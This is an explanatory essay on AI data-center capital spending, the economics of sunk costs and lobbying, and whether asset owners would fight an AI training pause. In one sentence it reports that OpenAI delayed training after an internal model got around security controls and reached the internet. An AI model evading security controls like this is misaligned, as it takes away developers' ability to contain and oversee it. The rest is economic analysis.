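# Sunk data-center capital and lobbying against an AI pause

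## What would it mean for an AI pause to strand data-center capital?

A data center is a building that houses computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Companies that develop AI need very large ones, full of specialized chips, and spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on them. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran 2026) cited projections of $650 billion for 2026, and company plans have since passed that figure. Accountants class this money as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets, such as buildings, chips and power equipment, that the owner expects to earn back over several years.

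An AI pause is a deliberate halt or limit on some part of AI development, usually for safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, traces the idea to 2023 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now wants the industry to slow down but not stop. Some members of Congress have drafted bills that go much further.

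One reason to doubt that a pause will happen, or that it would last, concerns the money already in the ground. The argument is a chain with four links:

1. Companies, lenders and utilities have committed a great deal of capital to AI.
2. A pause would cut the value of that capital.
3. The losses would fall on a few organized groups.
4. Those groups would lobby against the pause and get their way.

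Any of these can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence. Owners might recover much of the capital by selling chips or using them for other work. A pause that only keeps competitors from building might leave existing data centers at least as valuable as before. The losses might be spread thinly over millions of shareholders and savers who have no lobbyist, or fall on companies that want different things from Washington. And a lobby with a lot at stake can still lose, particularly when public opinion is against it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

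Because the conclusion needs all four links, modest doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance of holding, provided the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain about 24%. A pause could still face opposition for other reasons. AP reports that President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry, partly because he sees it as an engine of the stock market and partly because he sees it as critical to global competition. The stock market concern fits the chain reasonably well, but international rivalry would be a reason to oppose a pause even if every data center in the country had already paid for itself.

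### What an owner can lose

Suppose a company buys a cluster, a large group of AI chips wired together to work on one job, for $10 billion (the numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple). It expects to rent the cluster out for five years at $4 billion a year. Electricity, staff and repairs cost $1 billion a year. The company has also signed a take-or-pay contract for grid capacity, under which it pays $200 million a year for ten years whether or not it uses the capacity.

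A company that has spent $10 billion on a cluster and owes $2 billion under a power contract has committed $12 billion in capital. If it changed its mind, it could sell the cluster for perhaps $6 billion, since a buyer would have to move and reinstall the machines, but it could not get out of the power contract. The remaining $6 billion is its sunk cost, the part of its committed capital that it could not recover by selling, cancelling or reusing what it bought.

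Sunk cost is money the owner has already spent. The owner still hopes to earn the cluster's quasi-rent, the amount an existing asset earns above its running costs. Here that is $3 billion a year, or $15 billion over five years. The running costs exclude the power contract, because the company pays that bill even if the cluster sits idle.

Now suppose a pause halves the price of AI computing for the whole five years, and that buyers of second-hand clusters lose interest too.

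| $ billion | Without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | 4 | 2 |
| Running costs per year | 1 | 1 |
| Quasi-rent per year | 3 | 1 |
| Quasi-rent over five years | 15 | 5 |
| Resale value of the cluster | 6 | 2 |
| Sunk cost, including the power contract | 6 | 10 |

The cluster has become a stranded asset, meaning it has lost much of its value before the end of its expected life because policy, technology or demand has changed. The owner would still run it, since $1 billion a year is better than nothing. A stranded data center can therefore look busy from the outside. The company would do better to switch the machines off only if revenue fell below $1 billion a year.

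The sunk cost rises from $6 billion to $10 billion even though the company has spent nothing more. Resale prices from ordinary times reflect what an owner could recover if it alone ran into trouble. A pause would hit most of the likely buyers at once, so estimates based on those prices will tend to understate the loss.

The loss also depends on how long the pause lasts. If it lasted only the first two years and prices then recovered completely, the owner would lose $4 billion of quasi-rent instead of $10 billion. The owner could not recover that $4 billion later, because chips age and newer ones undercut them. A building or a grid connection, which can last for decades, would lose a much smaller share of its earning life.

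The phrase "sunk cost" can also mislead about motives, because the company's reason to lobby is the $10 billion of future earnings. The purchase price by itself gives it no reason to lobby, since textbook economics tells a company to ignore money it cannot get back. Chips that lose value on the schedule the owner planned for are wearing out, not stranded. A new generation of chips that did the same work at half the cost could also strand the cluster without any government involvement, so any estimate of what a pause destroys has to subtract the value that new technology would have destroyed anyway.

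### Training and inference

Whether a pause would halve the price of computing depends on which kind of computing it stops. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users, as when a chatbot answers a question. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining, the stage in which a model develops its basic abilities, as the longest and most expensive part of building one.

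A developer pays to train a model before it earns anything, while inference brings in revenue as customers use it. Much of the same hardware can do both, though the fast connections between chips that giant training runs need are worth less to a company that mostly runs inference. A halt to training would therefore free chips for inference, and the owners' losses would depend on the demand for it.

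Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, built a model of a pause in May 2026 in which spending on training falls by 90% at the start, and cheaper computing then offsets part of the fall by drawing in more inference. He guesses how much of AI's near-term economic value requires new frontier training runs, trying values from 0.25 to 0.8, where higher values mean more dependence. The range is wide because there is little evidence. If customers are content with today's models, a pause on training may do little harm to the data centers that serve them. If they pay mainly for the newest model, inference would stop growing soon after training did.

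### Three kinds of pause

People use the word "pause" for measures that would do very different things to this capital.

A frontier training pause is a halt or cap on training models more capable than today's, while existing models stay in use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill would suspend the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had issued safety rules. It would also ban "superintelligence", which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. In McCluskey's scenario, which is also a frontier training pause, an international agency enforces limits on data centers above a certain power for two years from the start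 of 2028. He adds a 15% slowdown in other high-performance computing because he thinks regulators could not separate the research they want to stop from harmless work.

AI companies' voluntary steps have been smaller. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security controls and onto the internet. Anthropic's smaller research projects have continued, according to UA.News. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research still running, would put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. His estimate is about safety, not money, but it suggests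 that much of a company's work can continue through such a delay, which would keep its chips in use.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to ask governments for, which matters to data-center owners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his proposals is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He also prefers caps on the computing that companies devote to AI research. Such caps cut demand for chips directly, while a waiting period restricts what a company does with a new model but leaves its machines free to serve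 customers.

A construction moratorium temporarily bans building or connecting new data centers, while existing ones keep running. It does not pause AI, because a company can still train more powerful models in its existing buildings or build in a state without a ban. Moratoriums also tend to have other purposes. New York's, the first to cover a whole state, blocks new large data centers for up to a year to protect the environment and the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). New Mexico may be next. Its governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to order a pause on new large projects on her first day in office, and KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that legislators are discussing a moratorium that could last 18 months.

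A data-center moratorium and a training pause can have opposite effects on owners, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because Sanders is behind federal bills for both. A moratorium hurts a developer that has bought land and ordered equipment but has no permit. It may help a company whose data center is already running, since customers have fewer alternatives. The outcomes of local fights over moratoriums are therefore weak evidence of how the industry would respond to limits on training.

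A full halt would stop training and much of the use of existing AI systems. This is the case in which the company in the example might earn less than its running costs and switch the cluster off. The leading proposals in Congress that AP describes do not include a full halt. The nearest would require certain AI companies to keep a "kill switch" so that they can stop their own systems after a breach, which would leave the rest of the industry running.

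### Who could lose

The groups with something at stake hold quite different assets and claims:

- Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, own chip designs and unsold stock, and hold orders for chips they have yet to deliver.
- Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies that build their own data centers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), own buildings and chips and have contracts with customers for computing.
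- AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic own their models and owe other companies for the computing they have reserved.
- Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius own AI chips that they borrowed money to buy, and have a claim to rent from the companies that use them.
- Lenders have a claim to interest and repayment, and shareholders to whatever profit is left after that.
- Electric utilities and power suppliers own lines, substations and plants that serve data centers, and some have a claim to minimum payments and exit fees under large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very large customers.
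- Host communities generally own no part of a data center but may count on its taxes, though Tran notes that tax breaks often cancel some or all of the gain.

Some companies fall into several of these categories. Alphabet designs AI chips, rents out cloud computing and trains its own models, and a pause could affect those businesses differently.

Households are not on the list because few of them have a lobbyist, but they could end up paying part of the cost. Utilities often spread the cost of new power lines and plants over all their customers, as Tran explains, so if a data center stopped paying, the others would have to cover more of it. In a non-binding compact with the White House, major AI developers have promised to pay for the new power infrastructure they need and to sign long-term energy contracts so that households don't pay if projects underperform.

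### A live question with indirect evidence

McCluskey built his model because he was concerned about his own investments and wanted to predict how strong the political opposition to a pause would be. His median result, a fall of more than a quarter in the S&P 500 share index, led him to expect moderate pressure to weaken the pause. AP reports that an advocacy group, Irreplaceable, has since begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. Sanders plans to bring his bill back in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

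As of early December 2026, no government was known to have imposed a frontier training pause. The Trump administration has a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the two sides set on 3 December for outside auditors, internal controls and board reviews, but the list does not include a halt to training.

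Nobody has yet observed how the owners of AI data centers respond when a government strands their assets. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI are closest in form because they involve training frontier models, but a company that chooses its own pause can set the length, can continue its other projects, and has no reason to lobby against its own decision. Moratoriums do involve governments, but they leave existing data centers alone. Financial models can estimate the loss, although McCluskey warns that his figures rest on some fairly arbitrary assumptions, but they don't show who would organize or whether they would win. The best evidence on those questions comes from how the same companies behave in other political fights and from older industries whose assets governments did strand.

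## Why would owners of existing assets lobby harder than companies that only have plans?

If companies lobby for future quasi-rents and ignore their sunk costs, it is odd to claim that sunk capital matters in politics. A policy that makes data centers less profitable ought to bother a company that is thinking of building one as much as a company that already owns one.

Owners of existing assets can lose more from a new policy because they can't recover the money they have already spent. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a data center costs 100 to build and never wears out, and investors can earn 10% a year elsewhere. Nobody builds without expecting at least 10 a year after running costs. If a new policy then cuts earnings to 6, a company that only has plans can drop them, invest its 100 in something else and still earn 10 a year. A company that has already built can't get its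 100 back, so it earns only 6. It would pay up to 4 a year to reverse the policy, while the company with plans would pay almost nothing.

An owner's past spending matters only because it closed off alternatives. A company that has signed a take-or-pay contract, or placed a chip order it can't cancel, is in much the same position as an owner even if construction hasn't started.

### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

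Companies that have a reason to lobby may still not do it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that groups often fail to pursue interests all their members share, because each member benefits whether or not it helps to pay. Economists call this free riding. If lobbying ends a pause, the pause ends for every data center owner, including those that contributed nothing.

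Small groups have less trouble funding a shared lobbying campaign. Suppose ending a pause is worth $40 billion to data center owners and a successful campaign costs $1 billion. A company with a quarter of the industry's capital would gain $10 billion, so it would pay for the whole campaign alone if it had to. If 10,000 companies shared the gain equally, each would get $4 million and none would pay for the campaign. Members of the public have even less reason to pay, since most policies affect each of them only a little.

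In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) summarizes his scheme. Agricultural subsidies benefit a few and cost everyone a little, so the beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone resists. Wilson called this client politics. Clean air rules benefit many people at the expense of a few, and he called this entrepreneurial politics because someone, often an advocacy group, has to organize the many who would benefit. When costs and benefits both fall on a few people, interest groups fight each other, and when both are widespread, the outcome depends on what most voters want.

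A pause on frontier training resembles clean-air regulation, because everyone would benefit from a lower risk of disaster while a few companies would bear much of the cost. Under Wilson's scheme, such a policy should be hard to pass, but governments do regulate air pollution. A construction moratorium is harder to classify. Like a farm subsidy, it would benefit a small group, the owners of existing data centers, while their customers each paid a little more, but developers without permits would fight it.

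Olson and Wilson explain why a handful of companies can beat the public, but not why companies that own data centers would lobby harder than an equally small group that only plans to build them.

### Why newcomers spoil the gains from lobbying

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (2007) starts from the fact that the most protected industries in the United States and Europe, including steel, textiles, shipbuilding and agriculture, have been in decline for decades. This is surprising if lobbying buys protection, because a growing industry has more money to spend and politicians should value it just as much.

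In the model, each industry switches at random between high and low demand. A company pays a fixed cost to enter an industry and can't recover it. The government sets a subsidy for each industry and cares about both the public's welfare and contributions from lobbies. A small departure from the policy that is best for the public does very little harm but moves a lot of money to the industry, so the industry can compensate the government for the harm and still come out ahead. If no new company could ever enter, every industry would lobby, whether its demand was high or low.

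New companies keep entering an industry until a company there is worth no more than it costs to set one up. When demand is high, companies are already worth only that much, so a subsidy attracts newcomers, who compete until the gain is gone. The existing companies would have wasted the money they spent lobbying for it. When demand is low, companies are worth less than the cost of entry, so nobody wants to enter and the existing companies keep whatever a subsidy adds, at least until returns climb back to normal. As a result, only companies in low-demand industries lobby for subsidies.

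The data center that costs 100 and needs to earn 10 a year shows how this works, and how it applies to a pause:

| Earnings now | What the owner lobbies for | Earnings if it succeeds | Would others build? | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A policy that adds 3 | 9 | No, since 9 is less than 10 | 3 a year |
| 10 | A policy that adds 3 | 13 | Yes, until earnings fall back to 10 | Nothing in the long run |
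| 6, because of a training pause | An end to the pause | 10 | No | 4 a year |
| 13, because of a construction moratorium | Keeping the moratorium | 13 | They want to, but can't | 3 a year |

The same owner would lobby to end a training pause and to keep a construction moratorium. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud warn more generally that a government that combines protection with limits on entry gives every industry, including the growing ones, a reason to lobby. A shortage of grid connections would limit entry as a legal ban does, for as long as the shortage lasted. But a moratorium in a single state would raise earnings by much less than 3 if developers could build across the border.

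The model also shows why it matters how long owners expect a pause to last. When an industry is going through a bad spell, a company in it is worth

V = (b + λF) / (r + λ)

where b is what it earns each year during the bad spell, F is the cost of entry, r is the interest rate and λ is the yearly rate at which bad spells end. With b at 6, F at 100 and r at 10%, a pause that owners expect to be permanent (λ = 0) leaves the data center worth 60. If they expect it to last two years on average (λ = 0.5), the data center is worth about 93. The owner loses 40 in one case and 7 in the other, so it would spend far less to fight a pause that it believed would be short. For AI chips the difference would be smaller. The model's capital doesn't depreciate, whereas two years is a large part of a chip's working life.

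If the bad spell is permanent, companies in the model slowly close and nobody replaces them, so the survivors recover. In a long pause, owners might similarly stop replacing worn-out chips. The price of the remaining computing would then rise, and owners would have less to gain by ending the pause. If so, the model implies that opposition would be strongest in the first few years.

Economists have documented many times that declining industries get more than their share of protection, but the role of sunk costs is less certain. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud report early results from American lobbying data, in which a fall in demand had no significant effect on lobbying by itself. It did raise lobbying where more of an industry's capital was sunk, as the theory predicts, but only in some versions of the analysis, so the evidence is not strong.

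Plans might also have weaker defenders for a reason that Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud review. The economist Anne Krueger thought that people care more about individuals they can identify than about those they can't. A subsidy to a failing factory saves the jobs of its current workers, while a subsidy to a growing industry creates jobs for people nobody can identify yet.

In a 1991 article, Fernandez and Rodrik got a similar result without relying on psychology. Suppose 45% of workers are in an industry that a reform would help and 55% are in one it would hurt. The reform would eventually move enough workers to put 60% of them in the industry it helps. Each worker in the larger industry has only a 15 in 55 chance of moving, so that industry may vote the reform down even though most workers would have ended up benefiting. Similarly, a town that already taxes a data center knows what it would lose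 if the data center closed, but a town that would have attracted one in 2030 doesn't know that it has anything at stake.

### How investment creates defenders for a policy

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud acknowledge that their model has a second possible outcome, in which growing industries also lobby. If a growing industry won a subsidy and newcomers entered because of it, the industry would become too crowded to do without the subsidy and would have to keep defending it. They think this unlikely, because companies would be no better off in good times and worse off in bad ones. But it raises the question of what happens when companies invest because they expect a policy to continue.

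Coate and Morris (1995) address this question directly in *Policy Persistence*. They point out that interest groups' defense of policies doesn't fully explain why policies outlive their purpose. Farmers organized well enough to keep a subsidy were presumably organized well enough to get it in the first place, so the subsidy's existence alone doesn't explain why it persists. Introducing the policy must somehow change the politics.

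They argue that companies spend money to take advantage of the policy, which raises what they would pay to keep it. In their model, a company chooses between two lines of business, A and B, and a policy favors B. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the company earns 10 in A, 14 in B with the policy and 6 in B without it, and that switching costs 3.

- If the company is in A, the policy lets it switch and earn 14 − 3 = 11 instead of 10, so the policy is worth 1 to it.
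- If the company is already in B, losing the policy would make it switch back and earn 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 14, so the policy is worth 7 to it.

The difference is 6, twice the switching cost of 3, because the company has already paid to enter B and would have to pay again to leave. Politicians in the model also become easier to persuade, because ending the policy would now waste money on switching back. A company that would not have lobbied to introduce the policy will therefore lobby to keep it.

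The United States currently lets companies train increasingly powerful models, and companies have built data centers on the assumption that this will continue. They now have more to lose from a pause than they did before they built. A long pause could gain defenders in the same way, since companies might invest in safety testing or inference-only data centers and then have reason to oppose a sudden return to unrestricted training. A six-week delay would be too short for companies to make those investments.

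Coate and Morris state that their result assumes only the company can lobby and voters can't respond by electing someone tougher. Neither assumption fits AI very well, given the campaign for a halt and the public's unease. They also discuss a rival explanation, that people fight harder to keep something than to get it, which could produce the same behavior without any sunk capital. Their own theory also implies that policies should last longer where the sunk investment is larger, which gives a way to tell the two explanations apart.

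Policies do last. *How long do policy changes matter* follows more than 800 American state policies that voters decided in close referendums from 1900 onward. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Policies that narrowly passed should be similar to those that narrowly failed, so this is good evidence that the vote itself made the difference. It is weaker evidence that sunk capital explains the persistence, since the same persistence appears across many topics.

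### Do companies with immovable assets really lobby more?

Economists call an asset specific if it would be worth much less in any other use. Alt, Carlsen and colleagues (1999), in *Asset Specificity and the Political Behavior of Firms*, tested whether companies with specific assets lobby more, using Norwegian companies in the 1980s. Norway suited the test because the oil boom had left its government with money for subsidies. They estimated how specific a company's assets were from its spending on research and development and from how hard it was for its workers to move to other jobs. They measured lobbying by whether managers and workers together approached parliament or the government on the company's behalf. Companies with more specific assets were more likely to do this, after allowing for their size and how much they exported.

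Joint lobbying is a revealing measure because managers and workers who disagree about wages will cooperate if neither can easily leave. The measures of specificity are less direct, since a company that does a lot of research may approach the government for research grants. AI researchers who could easily find other work would have less reason than Norwegian factory workers to join their employer's campaign.

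Egerod and Justesen (2022), in *Asset Specificity, Corporate Protection and Trade Policy*, used newer data on companies in 19 jurisdictions that had asked for protection against cheap imports. They measured asset specificity by the share of a company's assets in property, plant and equipment, and found that governments gave more protection to companies with more specific assets. Almost everything in a data center counts as property, plant and equipment, so by this measure AI companies with their own data centers would be among those with the most to defend.

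The sunk-capital argument probably overstates what owners would lose in a training pause, because much of their equipment can switch to inference. Owners who have spent heavily on the fast networking for giant training runs have more reason to fight a training pause than owners whose machines mostly answer customers' questions. Switching would be little help in a full halt that also covered inference.

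### Power rises and falls with the value of assets

Colgan and colleagues describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. Climate change and climate policy alter what those assets are worth. Colgan and colleagues assume that owners of more valuable assets have more political power, so a policy that reduces the value of oil fields makes the next such policy easier to pass. They call the contest "existential politics" when an owner could lose something essential altogether.

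If a pause halved the value of a company's data centers, the company would have more reason to lobby but might have less money and influence to do it with, which counts against Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's argument in one respect. Which effect is stronger will probably depend on what else the company owns. A hyperscaler with large profits from advertising or online shopping could pay for a long campaign, while a neocloud that had borrowed to buy its chips might be too busy trying to survive.

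Selling the assets wouldn't remove the opposition. Colgan and colleagues note that someone who buys a coal mine acquires the seller's interest in keeping coal profitable. A buyer of AI chips could have just as strong an interest in ending a pause, because someone who bought a cluster cheaply during the pause would make a large profit when the pause ended.

An industry that puts up little opposition may not have accepted regulation. In the 1980s and early 1990s, owners of fossil fuel assets put little effort into fighting environmentalists. They relied on their importance to the economy and on casting doubt on climate science, and began to mobilize actively only when demands for climate policy grew. If AI companies spend little on opposing a training pause while no such law is close to passing, that is weak evidence of what they would do if one were.

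Owners of assets threatened by climate change have slowly become a lobby for climate policy, and in 2017 investors holding $22 trillion signed a letter supporting the Paris Agreement. An equivalent lobby for an AI pause is harder to name. Publishers and software companies that fear competition from AI might qualify, but they would gain more from limits on how people use today's models than from a pause in training new ones.

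### Exemptions, rivals and growth

The argument so far treats the owners as a group with a common interest, and Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud assume that each industry lobbies as if it were one company. Free riding may not be a serious problem for AI, because a few very large companies own so much of the capital. But a large company can also lobby for something only it will get, such as an exemption from a pause or a license to keep training under supervision. That may be worth more to it than ending the pause for everyone, since its competitors would still be paused. Egerod and Justesen found that companies do compete with one another for trade protection. If AI companies competed for exemptions, the pause might survive with some companies exempt.

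Companies may support a rule that costs them money if it costs their rivals more, which Colgan and colleagues call strategic repositioning. They mention that Exxon backed a small carbon tax to head off stricter rules. An AI lab with the best model might accept a pause that kept everyone else behind it, while a lab in third place would have good reason to object. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, which suggests that AI companies don't all want the same thing.

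The biggest problem is that AI is a growing industry, and Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model implies that companies in growing industries shouldn't bother to lobby for favors, because newcomers will compete the gains away. This holds only if newcomers enter. Philippon and Gutierrez, in *The Failure of Free Entry*, found that new American companies used to enter industries where existing companies had a high market value relative to the cost of their assets, but that this link had disappeared by the 2000s. They attribute the change to lobbying and regulation. If entry is that weak in AI, companies can keep what they win while they are growing, so lobbying for growth makes sense.

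A company with only plans can have more at stake than an owner. The company that gave up its plans and invested elsewhere lost almost nothing because it had expected to earn only the normal 10 a year. If it had instead had a lead over its competitors and expected 20 a year from its next data center, a pause that stopped the project would cost it 10 a year, compared with 4 for the owner whose earnings fell from 10 to 6.

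If companies oppose a pause to protect money already sunk into specialized equipment, those with the most invested should lobby hardest, and their lobbying should ease as the equipment wears out. If they oppose it because they hope to grow, labs that rent all their computing could be the fiercest opponents, and compensating the owners of idle data centers would do little to win those labs over.

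## How much money is committed, and how much of it could not be recovered?

News reports in late 2026 gave totals for the cost of the AI boom ranging from $700 billion to $10 trillion. The totals differ mainly because some cover money already spent, others money owed under contracts, and others money that companies only hope to spend. In a pause, a company that had paid for chips would have to find another use for them, one that had signed a lease would have to keep paying or find a way out of it, and one that had only announced a plan could drop it.

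### Money already spent

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their total for the first nine months of the year at over $515 billion.

| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 ($ billion) | Plan for the year, as of October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
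| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 720–740 |

Press totals for the year run from about $700 billion, a round number, to $745 billion, the top of the range the companies gave in July. Since then Microsoft has cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering computing capacity. Totals also depend on whether they include finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit.

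Microsoft's $170 billion may not belong in a total for 2026, because the company's financial year ends in June. *微軟資本支出低於預期*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the figure as the plan for the year to June 2027 in one passage and for calendar 2027 in another. Correcting for this could move the total by tens of billions of dollars but wouldn't change its scale. Not all of the money is for AI, either. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon also runs shops and a delivery network.

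### Money owed

The four companies have signed contracts for far more than they have spent this year. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at the end of September, Alphabet had committed to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other items, including video rights. It had also signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started, and guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centers and power equipment. The purchase commitments had been $811 billion in June, nearly $500 billion more than in March. Only about $200 billion of the June total was due within a year, according to *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Alphabet therefore has some time to renegotiate the rest.

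These promises don't appear as debt on a company's balance sheet. American accounting rules put a lease on the balance sheet only when the tenant can start using the property, and keep a purchase commitment off it until the supplier delivers. Readers have to find the amounts in footnotes. Sean (2026) points out in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon count purchase commitments differently.

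Several institutions have tried to add up the commitments. Dagens PS's *AI-jättarnas dolda skuld växer* reports an estimate by the research institute of Flossbach von Storch, a German asset manager. UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* breaks down the Federal Reserve's total, and Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* covers the European Central Bank's.

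| Who counted | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Flossbach von Storch | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | $2.7 trillion, of which $1.1 trillion is leases |
| Federal Reserve | The same five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Over $3 trillion, of which over $1 trillion is leases |
| European Central Bank | The Federal Reserve's seven and Anthropic | $4.5 trillion |

The lease figures are already out of date. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean 2026) puts the leases that the first five companies have signed but not begun at about $1.3 trillion, compared with $68 billion five years ago by Flossbach von Storch's count.

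These totals overstate what the companies owe in today's money. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, in a speech quoted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026), called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". A nominal total counts a dollar due in 2040 the same as a dollar due tomorrow. A company that owes $1 billion a year for 15 years has $15 billion of nominal commitments. At an interest rate of 5.5%, roughly what the hyperscalers pay on new ten-year bonds, it could cover them with about $10 billion today.

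The Federal Reserve's total is a maximum, but most of it doesn't depend on something going wrong. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies made up about 4%. That share looks low beside Alphabet's $98.5 billion and Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for a single campus in Ohio, though Nvidia's guarantee takes effect only as the leases begin.

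Adding up different companies' commitments can also count the same computers twice. OpenAI has a contract worth about $300 billion for computing power from Oracle, and Oracle has to lease data centers and buy chips to supply it, so both companies' commitments pay for the same machines. The European total is probably more prone to this problem than the others because it includes both an AI lab and the cloud companies that serve it.

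The cloud companies' expected earnings depend heavily on contracts with AI labs. Oracle's customers have signed contracts for $664 billion of services that it has yet to deliver, and Software Strategies Blog cites a Citi estimate that the hyperscalers' combined backlog was about $1.7 trillion by mid-2026. The companies will collect all of this money only if their customers can pay, and OpenAI still loses billions of dollars a year.

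A data center's costs may also continue after its customer's contract ends. Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom*, which uses figures from 2025, describes a data center that Oracle leased for 15 years to serve OpenAI. OpenAI's contract with Oracle runs for five years. If OpenAI left when that contract ended, Oracle would owe ten more years of rent and would need another customer.

### Money only announced

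All four hyperscalers are likely to spend more in 2027, but they have mostly not given figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion combined. Bank of America estimates $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest companies, according to the German investor article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. Nvidia sells chips to these companies, so her forecast is not neutral.

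Projections that cover more years are larger and less certain. Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, projects over $10 trillion of American spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, also reports an estimate by Bernstein, an investment research firm, that only about 35% of the planned American pipeline is credible. RegLayer, which tracks regulation, counted at least 47 large projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that opponents or officials blocked, in 2026.

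Some projects are only partly committed. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has contracts that could bring in $430 billion, largely from OpenAI. It needs $174 billion of capital to carry them out and has not yet completed a data center. Nebius has raised only about a fifth of the roughly $250 billion that its planned expansion would cost.

If Bernstein is right, nearly two-thirds of the pipeline was never likely to be built, so those projects should not be counted among the assets a pause would strand. An industry that wanted to make a pause look expensive would still have good reason to quote the figure for the full pipeline.

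### When a customer can leave

A company may not have to pay everything it has committed to under a contract. Some leases let the tenant cancel if the developer delivers the data center late. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion agreement with Nscale, a British neocloud, if Nscale misses its deadlines for raising money or delivering capacity. Nscale had 25,000 advanced AI chips running in August and plans to have nearly 500,000, so it has a lot to build in a limited time.

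A tenant that cancels its lease avoids years of rent and leaves the developer with a half-finished building and a construction loan. The threat of cancelling also gives the tenant bargaining power. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner that is building a data center in Texas to serve Anthropic, recently obtained more time to deliver it, but agreed to pay the first $359 million of any cost overruns.

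Guarantees can shift losses to the companies best able to bear them. Nvidia, for example, would have to pay on its Ohio guarantee if a tenant became insolvent or stopped paying rent, so it could lose money on a data center it neither owns nor uses.

Late-delivery clauses could free some tenants from their leases during a construction moratorium, if it delayed their sites for long enough and their contracts didn't excuse delays caused by a government. A pause on frontier training wouldn't delay any buildings, so a lab that had rented a data center to train a model would still owe the rent unless it had negotiated a separate right to leave.

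### What owners could do with each layer

How much a company can recover from assets it has already bought depends on who else would want them. Companies spend the most on chips and networking equipment, which also have the shortest useful lives. Alphabet told investors in October that servers and networking equipment had made up about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure that quarter and generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went into data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. About 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes to short-lived equipment, up from 50% a year earlier.

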